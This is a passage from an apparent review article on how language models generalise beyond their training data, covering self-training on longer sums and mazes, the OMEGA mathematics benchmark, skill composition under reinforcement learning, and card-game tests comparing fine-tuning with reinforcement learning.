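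Good scores on larger puzzles also can't rule out a shortcut that works at every size. Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on knights-and-knaves puzzles and found that training on one size generally improved accuracy on others. But the models scored close to zero when knights lied and knaves told the truth. They had apparently learned something that worked on puzzles with more people but depended on the usual meaning of "knight".

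The written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a Qwen model with rewards based on final answers and output format, again on puzzles with three to seven people. On eight-person puzzles, 94% of its answers were right, but only 48% were both right and supported by valid reasoning, according to another language model. For a model whose reward also required each step to pass a formal check, those figures were 97% and 81%. The two models' answer scores differ by only 3 points, so scoring only the answers to larger puzzles would have missed most of the difference in their reasoning.

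## Extending the training range to longer sums and larger mazes

In most of the puzzle experiments, larger puzzles appeared only in the test. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) instead had a model solve problems slightly larger than those it had trained on, added its answers to the training set, and repeated this for dozens of rounds. Starting with correct answers to sums of up to 16 digits, a small model learned to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. This is the main evidence that self-training can greatly improve out-of-distribution (OOD) results, although problems that are OOD at first later become training data.

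### Why length exposes shortcuts

In school addition, you add the two digits in a column and any carry, write one digit and pass the new carry to the next column. Every column follows the same rule, so the method works for numbers of any length. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, may learn a narrower method. Many transformers mark each position in the text with its own set of numbers, called an absolute position embedding. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) explains that such a model must learn the rules of addition separately for every position. After training on numbers of up to five digits, it can add the digits in positions 1 to 5 but hasn't learned how to add those in position 6.

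An in-distribution (ID) test can't detect a shortcut that fails at unfamiliar positions, because every position in the test is familiar. Longer sums can, and researchers call success on them length generalisation. Models can also fail on longer inputs for other reasons. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), randomly shifting the positions during training, so that the model had seen every position in the test, improved results on longer sequences but didn't make them perfect.

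Even a model with a sound method may score lower on longer sums, because more digits mean more chances for a mistake. A gradual decline therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, though a sudden collapse just past the training range is stronger evidence of one.

### One round on addition

Lee and colleagues mostly used a transformer with 14 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and no position embeddings. For ordinary addition, the first round went as follows:

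1. The researchers trained the model on 2 million correct sums of numbers with 1 to 10 digits.
2. The model answered 50,000 random 11-digit sums.
3. A filter compared the lengths of the answers. The sum of two 11-digit numbers has 11 or 12 digits, so if the longest answer has 12, the filter drops any with fewer than 10.
4. The model trained for another 3,000 steps on the old and new sums together, with about half of the examples coming from the newest set. The next round used 12-digit sums.

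Suppose one of the new problems is 48,213,907,562 + 71,904,386,115, which equals 120,118,293,677. If the model leaves out three digits, the filter removes its answer. If it gets one digit wrong and writes 120,118,293,577, the filter keeps the answer as training data because it has the right length.

Lee and colleagues also tried addition with all the numbers written backwards. This is easier for a transformer, which writes from left to right. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the far end of the sum. In reverse order, the model starts with the ones digit and at each step needs only the current column and the carry from the previous one.

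### How far the models got

| Task | Correct answers supplied | Range reached | Accuracy | Rounds | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 1–16 digits | 100 digits | Near perfect | About 84 | None |
| Ordinary addition | 1–10 digits | 70 digits | Above 98% | 60 | Answer length |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1–10 characters | Over 120 characters | Perfect | About 100 | None |
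| Multiplication with written steps | Up to 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Near perfect | 31 | Length and majority vote |

In the maze task, the model had to find the route between two points in a network without loops. Its training started with correct routes of up to nine steps in mazes with 30 points. Each round added one step and kept only routes on which three separately trained models agreed, which extended the model's range to 30 steps. In a second version, the routes stayed at nine steps but the mazes grew by three points per round. With the agreement filter, more than 99.7% of the new training answers were correct. Without a filter, performance got worse in both versions.

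Pretraining seemed to help. On reversed addition, Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters extended their range in fewer rounds than the small model trained from scratch, and the 3-billion-parameter model did best. But the Llama models also kept their position embeddings and were trained with a different set-up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

Lee and colleagues also found that in copying and reversed addition, models could handle more lengths beyond the training range with over 99% accuracy as training went on. The number of extra lengths rose roughly in line with the number of rounds, which let them add several lengths to the training range at once. For multiplication, a faster schedule reached 10 × 10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41.

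If the range can safely grow by a fixed percentage each round, it grows exponentially. At 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, going from 16 digits to 100 takes 20 rounds, compared with 84 at one digit per round. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves even faster growth for an artificial task that involves tracking a changing state, where each stage of self-training doubles the length the model can solve. However, the faster schedules for copying and reversed addition relied on information from outside the self-training loop, because Lee and colleagues used accuracy on test problems with known answers to decide which lengths to add.

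### Filtering without an answer key

The length filter works because models often stop too early on unfamiliar lengths. In multiplication, most wrong answers were too short, often because the model had skipped steps. On ordinary addition, performance collapsed within ten rounds without the filter but remained strong with it.

The majority vote relies on models making different mistakes. Lee and colleagues trained five models with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Part of this improvement comes from discarding problems on which the models disagreed, so the remaining problems may be easier than average.

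On 6 × 6 multiplication, accuracy after seven rounds was 13.7% without a filter. Filtering by length improved accuracy, filtering by voting improved it more, and using both brought it close to perfect. Generating five times as much unfiltered data made results worse. Voting was less effective when all five models trained on the same self-generated answers, which suggests that voting depends on keeping the models different.

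Neither filter would reliably catch a shortcut that all the models share. Voting, like the repeated judging in Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiments, removes random errors better than consistent ones.

For mazes, Lee and colleagues compared voting with a program that checked the route. Checking that every move followed a real connection was much more effective than checking only that the route ended at the right place. Voting did about as well as checking every move. The problem names the destination, so a model can end its route there without finding a valid path. Rewarding only final answers in mathematics likewise lets faulty reasoning pass.

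### The error avalanche

Without an answer key, a model's wrong answers at one length become training data for the next. Zhang and Parkes (2023) named this process "error avalanching" in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*. Even small losses in accuracy compound. If each round's answers were 98% as accurate as the last round's, accuracy would fall from 100% to 67% after 20 rounds and to 30% after 60.

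Zhang and Parkes had tried a similar loop on addition with ByT5, a pretrained model with 582 million parameters. After training on correct sums of up to six digits, the model simplified each longer sum one digit at a time and guessed the full answer after each simplification. It then trained to give the most common guess directly. The model reached 29 digits with over 98% accuracy after 22 steps of self-training, but accumulated errors eventually ended the run.

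Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong answers to the training data for reversed addition to test how much error a model can tolerate. Accuracy on the next lengths held up until the errors passed a threshold, then fell sharply. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Random answers of the right length did less harm than answers that imitated the model's own mistakes, such as missing digits or digits off by one.

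In a related test, they replaced answers to 19-digit sums with random numbers of the same length. The model still performed well when 80% of these answers were wrong, but it was also training on shorter sums with mostly correct answers. At the same level of accuracy, the model's own wrong answers hurt performance more than random ones, probably because its own errors may follow a faulty rule that it can learn, while random errors have no pattern.

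The models also memorised their mistakes. When a model answered 19-digit sums wrongly and then trained on those answers, its accuracy on those sums fell further in later rounds. But the model often kept improving on longer sums, so memorising some wrong answers didn't necessarily stop it from learning a more general method.

A reliable verifier prevents wrong answers from entering the loop, but the loop can still stall because too few answers pass. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, derive a minimum accuracy that training guarantees after each round. Leaving out a small correction, it has the form

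F(x) = 1 − γ − k/√x,

where x is the current accuracy, γ is a small share of unusually hard problems, and k shrinks as the number of training problems grows. With invented values of γ = 0 and k = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% has a guaranteed minimum of 63% after one round and 75% after two, levelling off near 77%. At a starting accuracy of 4%, the guarantee is zero, because the model produces too few correct answers to learn from. The same theory favours moderate steps in difficulty, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that problems far beyond the current range yield poor training data.

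### A failed repeat and a different way to make answers

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had much less success with the same basic loop. They trained a transformer of the same size on correct sums of three to seven digits and confirmed that it could handle eight-digit sums. They then added one digit per round and used the length filter. The model learned nine-digit sums in the first round but did not learn longer sums in the remaining 15 rounds.

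Shin and colleagues explain that the model could label nine-digit sums correctly but got most ten-digit sums wrong, although its wrong answers often had the right number of digits. Their initial training set was much smaller than Lee and colleagues' and covered a narrower range, which may be why the model extrapolated less. The loop evidently needs a model that already generalises a little beyond its training range, and the amount of generalisation is hard to predict.

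Their alternative builds the answer to a long sum from the answers to shorter sums. For example, 1133 + 2244 splits into 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77, which join to give 3377. The method fails when a carry crosses the join. In 1160 + 2245, the parts give 33 and 105, which join to give 33105 instead of 3405. A filter therefore removes sums with a carry at the join. From the same starting models, this approach reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

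The method also worked on larger grids, where the model solved one room at a time and the researchers' program joined the routes through corridors. A model that could solve 99.4% of single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. When the model labelled whole grids directly, it solved none with more than one room.

### Rare cases that an average hides

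Longer problems can still leave difficult parts of a task untested. In random addition, very long chains of carries are rare. All 20 columns of a random 20-digit sum produce a carry only about once in 160,000 sums, and each round of Lee and colleagues' training added 50,000 sums. They therefore built a separate test with at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain.

The models had trained on correct sums of up to 10 digits and on their own answers to sums of up to 19 digits. Accuracy on reversed addition stayed near perfect even when a carry passed through the whole number, but accuracy on ordinary addition fell to 80% for carry chains of 20. Both models had learned much more than a list of familiar cases, but a test on random sums would have missed most of the weakness in ordinary addition.

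Shin and colleagues found a far larger hidden failure. One of their tasks was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. They made training examples by joining two strings and using the longer of their two runs as the answer. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but this rule gives four. Removing such cases made the training answers correct, but left no examples in which the join created a longer run.

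After training, average accuracy on strings of 11 to 83 symbols was 97.6%. But accuracy was close to zero when a run crossing the join between the two original strings was three symbols longer than any run in either string. Two tests at the same string length could therefore produce very different accuracies, depending on how often they included such runs.

### A test set that becomes training data

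Each successful round of self-improvement turns some out-of-distribution problems into in-distribution ones. In ordinary addition, 20-digit sums are at first ten digits longer than any in the training data. After ten rounds, the model has trained on its own answers to 50,000 of these sums. A rising score on a fixed set of 20-digit sums then shows that self-improvement is working, but it no longer measures how well the model handles lengths it hasn't trained on.

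The claim that a model went from 16 digits to 100 can therefore mislead, because the 100-digit sums are far longer than those for which people supplied correct answers but only slightly longer than those in the model's latest training data. The result is still significant, since the model repeatedly had to extend its method at least one step beyond what it had practised to produce useful answers at each new length.

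An OOD test for such a loop has to move with the training range. If the longest training sum after round r has n(r) digits, researchers can test sums of n(r) + 5 digits after every round. They can also test at 1.5 × n(r) digits, because five extra digits extend a 10-digit range by 50% but a 100-digit range by only 5%. Lee and colleagues follow this principle by counting the extra lengths a model solves with over 99% accuracy. Growth in that count is better evidence of a general method than a high score at any single length.

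Researchers should also set aside problems longer than any the loop will reach, so that they can compare all rounds on the same test. Since training concentrates on length, some tests should vary another feature, such as the length of the carry chain.

### Where the method is harder to apply

Lee and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion parameters, and their tasks had an obvious measure of size, such as the number of digits or steps. People also chose the schedule for increasing that size. A mathematics problem can be hard because of one unfamiliar idea, and making it longer may not make it harder, so it is less clear what the next round of training should contain. *Teaching by Failure* (2025) avoids a fixed schedule by using a verifier to find problems the model gets wrong and training on those. This improved results on longer problems, but it requires a way to detect errors.

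Shin and colleagues applied the compositional method to a more practical task, training Qwen3.5-2B to write chains of text-processing commands. The model first learned 119 commands individually, then trained on chains of two to four that it had assembled from its own answers. On chains of two to six commands, it averaged 88% when all the commands had appeared in the training chains. When none had, it averaged 46%, although it could still write those commands correctly one at a time.

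## Harder, combined and unfamiliar mathematics problems

A mathematics problem can be harder because it needs more steps of the same method, as a long sum does, because it combines two methods, or because it calls for a new one. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that tests these changes separately. In its experiments, reinforcement learning often helped with harder versions of familiar problems, but it helped much less with combinations and hardly at all when a problem needed a new idea. Later studies found that models can learn to combine skills, usually when some of their training problems already require this.

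### Three kinds of shift

OMEGA has 40 problem generators covering arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. Each generator fills a template with new values, and a program computes the answer. The researchers designed each template around one strategy, so they know which strategies a model has practised. OMEGA pairs each training set with an in-distribution test and an out-of-distribution test.

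In an exploratory shift, the test problems need the same method as the training problems but are more complex. The model trains on problems with complexity δ ≤ δ₀, and the OOD test uses problems with δ > δ₀. Sun, Hu and colleagues choose δ₀ so that the base model solves fewer than half of the training problems, which leaves room for improvement. The measure of complexity depends on the generator. For the greatest common divisor of two integers, it is the number of digits, which is 4–7 at level 1, 10–12 at level 2 and 15–20 at level 3.

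One example problem is to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular octagon if every side of a rectangle must lie on a side or diagonal of the octagon. The test problem is to do the same for a dodecagon, which has 12 sides. Both can be solved by counting the rectangles whose sides run in each pair of perpendicular directions, then adding up the counts. The octagon has four such pairs, with 11, 11, 9 and 9 rectangles, or 40 in total. The dodecagon has six pairs and 315 rectangles.

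A compositional shift combines skills that the model practised separately. For the test to be fair, the training set must cover every skill involved, with problems hard enough for the model to learn from. The test must also require the model to use the skills together, so that using one after the other isn't enough.

In one example, the model practises finding the real roots of polynomials and the greatest common divisor of integers, such as 329 for 21,385 and 2,961. The test is then to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. Looking for a shared real root would fail, because x² + 1 has no real roots.

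A transformative shift makes the practised method unworkable. One training problem is to count the different five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The model can count case by case. There are 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem is to count the n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. At n = 50, there are 1,323 possible combinations of letter counts. Counting all 3ⁿ words and subtracting the three that repeat one letter n times is far easier, and gives 3ⁿ − 3.

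The type of shift depends on the training problems as well as the test. OMEGA also uses the dodecagon problem as a compositional test, for a model trained on overlaying rotated polygons and finding patterns in words.

### Accuracy before and after training

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, using GRPO with answers from the generators. Each run used 1,000 training problems from levels 1 and 2, split equally between two generators in the compositional runs. The exploratory OOD tests had 100 problems each, all from level 3, while the compositional and transformative tests had only 20 to 50.

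| Shift and training problems | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: logic puzzles | Up 61 points | Up 53 points |
| Exploratory: geometry | Up 31 points | Up 8 points |
| Compositional: rotated polygons and word patterns | 13% → about 82% on polygons, 6% → 22% on patterns | 5% → 20% |
| Transformative: matrix rank | Up 56 points | 70% → 40% |

The exploratory gains varied widely. The model still solved none of the level 3 problems about distributing letters among containers, and its accuracy on level 3 common divisors rose only from 6% to 10%. Its accuracy on level 5 divisors stayed at 3% after training on levels 1 to 4.

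Sun, Hu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning consistently narrows the ID–OOD gap, but in their averages for a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gap grew by 27 points. The model gained 51 points on ID problems and 24 on OOD ones. Still, a trick that works only on easy problems is unlikely to explain a 24-point gain on harder ones.

Most compositional scores changed little, and the score on common divisors of polynomials didn't improve. Transformative scores mostly stayed near zero. One exception was a 10-point gain on circle constructions, but the model's solutions showed that it was still using the old method on test problems simple enough for that method to work.

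The matrix result is the most suspicious because the OOD score fell sharply while the ID score rose. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent rows it has. During training, the model found ranks by elimination, a standard procedure of row operations. The test used a checkerboard of ones and zeros of any size, which has only two different rows and therefore a rank of 2. The base model often identified this pattern, but the trained model did so less often. On a test of 20 to 50 problems, though, a 30-point drop means only 6 to 15 fewer correct answers.

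OMEGA also includes results for four leading models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini), which scored close to 100% on the easiest problems and close to zero on the hardest. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later set of programming problems. GPT-5 wrote correct simulations of several bouncing objects about 80% of the time at the basic level and 10% at the medium level. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models of 2026 are much stronger.

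### A weak skill can look like a failure to combine

Sun, Hu and colleagues conclude that models which master two skills separately usually fail to integrate them. This doesn't apply to the run with polygons and word patterns, because the model never mastered the patterns. If a combined problem needed both skills, and each worked as often as it did on its own test, the model would score about 0.82 × 0.22, or 18%, which is close to its actual score of 20%. The comparison is rough, because a combined problem may need an easier or harder version of each skill, but it shows that a low score isn't necessarily a failure to combine skills.

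The researchers also checked whether the gains depended on which skills the model was trained on. They retrained it with one or both skills replaced, then gave it the same combined test.

| Training problems | Polygons and word patterns | Matrix rank and shuffled letters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5% | 30% |
| Both relevant skills | 20% | 38% |
| One skill replaced | 7% or 10% | 29% or 35% |
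| Both skills replaced | 2% | 12% |

The model scored best after training on both relevant skills, which suggests that some of what it learned carried over. A general improvement in answer format would have raised the scores whichever skills it practised. But many of the differences in score amount to only a few problems, so the pattern needs a larger test.

Some of the combined problems may also break OMEGA's conditions. The usual method for finding the common divisor of two polynomials is repeated division with remainders, as for integers, but a model that has practised only on integers still has to work out how to divide polynomials. Another test, meant to combine circle geometry with intersecting graphs, asks when a circle of radius 4 first touches the x-axis as its centre moves along the curve (t, t²) from t = 0. This reduces to solving t² = 4, which requires little of either skill.

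### Learning to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, more cleanly separated individual skills from the ability to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16, so a model couldn't guess what they did. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another adds a reversed copy to the end of a string. Applying the first and then the second to "tiheass" gives "tiheassaehit", while the opposite order gives "tiheasaehit".

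Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions individually through fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. Yuan, Chen and colleagues then trained copies of it on some of these functions, either singly or in pairs. The tests used the remaining functions, which the model had practised individually but never seen combined.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
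| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

The model that practised single functions scored about 90% on them. If it had applied two in a row at that accuracy, it would have solved about 81% of the pairs, but it solved less than 25%. This is much better evidence of a failure to combine skills than OMEGA's polygon result.

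Training on pairs of string functions helped even with functions the model had never combined and with longer chains. The benefit also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 95, 14 and 18 to reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills scored 17% on three-number problems, and reinforcement learning on single and paired string functions raised this to 35%. Without the basic Countdown skills, the same training didn't help.

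In Wu and colleagues' word problems and Qi and colleagues' puzzles, self-training mostly made models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce. Reinforcement learning seems to have done more than that on the string functions. On chains of five functions, the model trained on both single functions and pairs beat the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. If training had only made existing solutions more likely, we would expect the lead to shrink as the number of attempts grew, as it did on the easier problems.

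The table also suggests that fine-tuning on correct solutions teaches composition less effectively. Yuan, Chen and colleagues' comparison doesn't show why, because the methods differed in learning rate, how often the model wrote new solutions, and their use of incorrect solutions.

### Why the results disagree

Yuan, Chen and colleagues suggest that OMEGA found little composition because none of its training problems rewarded combining skills. Their own training run on single functions failed in a similar way, which supports this explanation.

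*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with lists, trees and other data structures. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a combined problem, it might then have to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps improved single-step results but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

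The two versions had the same number of training steps, but each sequence gave the model several operations to practise, so extra practice may explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it. In the hardest task, where the model merged the results of separate branches, every version did almost perfectly on the individual operations, but the version that had practised only those operations fell to nearly zero on larger combined problems.

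OMEGA tests whether a model will combine skills after practising them separately, whereas these more positive studies include some combinations in training and then test new or longer ones. Part of their success might come from handling greater length, as in the experiments on longer sums. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of new combinations by tracking how models structured their Countdown solutions. For example, (95 + 18) − 14 and 95 − (14 − 18) use the same numbers but group them differently. Training helped with both unseen groupings and larger sets of numbers, so the gain wasn't only in length. The model remained weaker on solutions whose more complex part was on the right, as in the second expression.

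Results also depend on how problems are combined. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a value in the next. Training on pairs of problems greatly improved accuracy on chains of three.

| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
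| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

This extends the positive result to mathematics, but the model can solve the chained problems one at a time. OMEGA is designed to exclude such cases, so these gains don't show that training would help a model work out how common divisors apply to polynomials.

The results in *Select and Improve* (2026) are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems helped only if the model had already seen two-part examples in supervised fine-tuning. Without them, it had no effect, even though the model knew the individual skills. Perhaps the model solved too few of the longer chains to receive a useful training signal. Yuan, Chen and colleagues started with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve.

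Sun, Cao and colleagues, however, report solid gains on combined programming problems after training on the skills separately. In one example, the model practises simulating a ball in a rotating box and a rotating object in a fixed box, and is then tested on a problem where both the object and the box rotate. Combining two pieces of code may be easier than combining two mathematical ideas, especially for a model that has seen a lot of code. Whether a model needs combined examples may therefore depend on how much it already knows about combining the skills.

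### When failure points to a shortcut

As with longer sums, a lower score on an exploratory test could come from a shortcut or from more chances for error. Sun, Hu and colleagues looked for evidence of either in DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix problems. As the matrices grew, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to less than 40%, while guesses about the answer became more common. Its calculations were more accurate on larger matrices, so arithmetic errors don't fully explain the lower scores. Guessing instead of calculating looks more like a shortcut, though the model may equally be guessing because the problem is too long for it.

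Wrong answers on compositional tests can show whether a model tried to combine the skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify a model's mistakes on chains of three functions. Before training on pairs of functions, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its responses, for example by analysing only one function. Reinforcement learning on pairs eliminated this mistake, and most of the remaining failures came from misapplying an individual function.

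Analysing only one function shows a narrow skill more than a shortcut. It fails on chains of functions, as a shortcut would, but it is the intended method for single-function problems. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports clearer signs of shortcuts in an artificial task where the researchers could check every step. Fine-tuning on correct solutions led to many shortcut-like steps, many of them invalid, while reinforcement learning mostly led to valid combinations that the model could reuse.

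Failure on a transformative problem is the weakest evidence of shortcut reasoning. A model that can't find 3ⁿ − 3 may have learned to count words case by case, which is a valid method, but lack the idea of counting everything and subtracting the exceptions. Giving the model that idea as a hint could test this. If it then solved the problem, the difficulty would lie in finding the method rather than carrying it out.

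The falling score on checkerboard matrices needs a different explanation, because the base model could often solve those problems. Training may have made the model apply elimination automatically, or damaged its performance in some other way. Sun, Hu and colleagues suggest that training entrenched a brittle rule, but they don't compare the wrong answers with the answers a particular rule would give.

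A model that fails after ordinary reinforcement learning may still be able to learn a new method. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on puzzles about programming a robot factory in an invented language. The model had failed every test puzzle in 128 attempts, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave it partial credit for each test case its program passed, before switching back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then its score rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This shows that the model learned a method it had lacked. It doesn't show that the model could invent one for an unfamiliar problem, because the test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles.

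## Changing card values or object names while keeping the structure

When a model's score falls on longer sums or combined problems, part of the fall may come from the extra difficulty. Researchers can largely avoid this by changing what a symbol stands for and keeping the rest of the problem the same. If a jack is worth 5 instead of 10, or train 0 becomes train 1, a sound method still works and needs no extra steps. Two tests of this kind had opposite results for reinforcement learning. In a card game, it helped a model handle new rules that a fine-tuned copy could not. In a task about trains, several models trained with it listed the answers instead of finding the rule.

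### The GeneralPoints card game

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, designed a game called GeneralPoints. The player gets four cards and must combine their values, using each card once, to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. The prompt always states which rule applies.

The hand ace, 3, king, 6 has a solution under both rules:

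- with the king as 10, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24;
- with the king as 13, 6 × (13 − 1) ÷ 3 = 24.

In the test, a model that has learned to read every king as 10 will give the first equation again. That answer is wrong because the hand no longer contains a 10.

Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B to use the right output format, then trained two copies of it with equal computing power. One copy continued with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from a solver program, which contained the card values and an equation but no reasoning. The other copy, the only one that was self-training, used reinforcement learning (RL) on its own attempts. A program gave each attempt 5 points for a legal equation that made 24, −1 for a legal equation that didn't, −2 for using numbers not in the hand, and −3 for other illegal equations.

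The researchers also ran a navigation task, in which the model learned to turn by compass direction and then had to use "left" and "right". The table gives OOD accuracy per hand in the card game and per step in navigation.

| Change in the test | Before the split | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
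| Directions, surroundings given as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, surroundings given as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour, black suits to red | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |

RL raised all the scores, while SFT lowered them. The colour test is the cleanest card test because it doesn't change the arithmetic, although the model still has to recognise the cards.

RL's improvement with text cards is much less impressive than the paper's title suggests. The trained model still failed on 85% of hands, even with up to five attempts and feedback after each mistake. Chu and colleagues show ID accuracy only as curves, but *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) lists an ID gain of 15.3 points beside the same 3.5-point OOD gain. If those figures describe the same run, RL also widened the ID–OOD gap by about 12 points.

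### When fine-tuning stops matters

Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment, saving the model at many points during SFT and starting RL from each saved copy. These are some of their results for Qwen-2.5-7B with GRPO.

| SFT checkpoint | ID, before → after RL | OOD, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1% → 20.6% | 19.7% → 16.7% |
| 800 | 46.6% → 47.7% | 14.1% → 19.7% |
| 1,600 | 67.5% → 73.1% | 12.8% → 9.8% |

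OOD accuracy was highest early in SFT and mostly lower afterwards, while ID accuracy more than tripled. RL recovered some of the lost OOD accuracy but never raised it above the early peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores an ability that SFT has damaged, and that RL seems to create new ability when it is compared only with the end of SFT.

RL also lowered OOD accuracy when it started from some checkpoints. From the last two, it raised ID accuracy at the same time, the combination that most suggests a shortcut. Many of the scores are multiples of 1/234, which suggests that the test had 234 hands. At that size, most of the individual changes could be chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be chance, because OOD accuracy rose from all eight checkpoints between 400 and 1,100 and fell from all eight others. If Chu and colleagues' text test was the same size, RL's 3.5-point gain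 there amounts to eight hands and could be chance, but SFT's 8.1-point loss is too large to be chance.

Jin and colleagues suggest that RL helps because many hands have several solutions. SFT raises the probability of the solver's equation and lowers the probability of other correct ones, while RL rewards any equation that works. They also argue that RL needs both right and wrong attempts to learn from, which would explain why it fails when it starts from very early or very late checkpoints.

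### New rules or new numbers?

Counting a jack as 11 changes the rule and also puts a number into the equation that never appeared in training. Chu and colleagues made sure that every OOD hand contained at least one such number. The reasoning takes the same steps, but the model has less practice with the arithmetic.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two changes by adding tests in which all face cards count as 5 or 7. It also included a "fake" test, where the prompt states a new rule but the program marks answers by the old one, so a model that ignores the prompt will score well. Each cell below gives the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then for Qwen2.5-7B.

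| Training | Face cards 10 (ID) | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71%, 61% | 0%, 23% | 0%, 6% | 68%, 1% |
| SFT on answers, with varied card values | 82%, 78% | 64%, 71% | 6%, 7% | 0%, 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 96%, 95% | 91%, 90% | 86%, 86% | 0%, 0% |
| SFT on worked reasoning, with varied card values | 97%, 96% | 93%, 93% | 89%, 89% | 0%, 0% |
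| RL after brief SFT on reasoning | 92%, 93% | 87%, 80% | 76%, 80% | 0%, 5% |

The first row is strong evidence that Llama learned a shortcut. Llama solved no hands under the new rules, yet 68% of its answers on the fake test were right by the old rule. For Qwen, that figure was only 1%, so its failures need another explanation.

Training with varied card values, such as 8 or 9 for all face cards, largely fixed the problem when face cards counted as 5 but barely helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The same two models solved only 3–4% of hands that included plain numbers from 14 to 19, which suggests that unfamiliar numbers were the main obstacle. Chu and colleagues' original test therefore can't show how much of the SFT copy's low score came from ignoring the rule.

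Lin and colleagues' other task, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, avoids the problem with numbers. The boards stay the same and only the names of the moves change, for example from "up" to "A". After SFT on answers, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the usual names and none with new ones. When the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the old names, Qwen solved 93%. Llama's results were almost identical. Using random words for the moves during training raised both models' scores to between 84% and 92% on three unseen sets of names.

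### Can fine-tuning generalise as well as reinforcement learning?

Chu and colleagues had also tried more varied data, fine-tuning on attempts that included mistakes and feedback. OOD accuracy still fell, and they concluded that memorisation was inherent in SFT. Lin and colleagues' results contradict this. In the card game, the choice between training on answers and training on worked reasoning mattered far more than the choice between SFT and RL.

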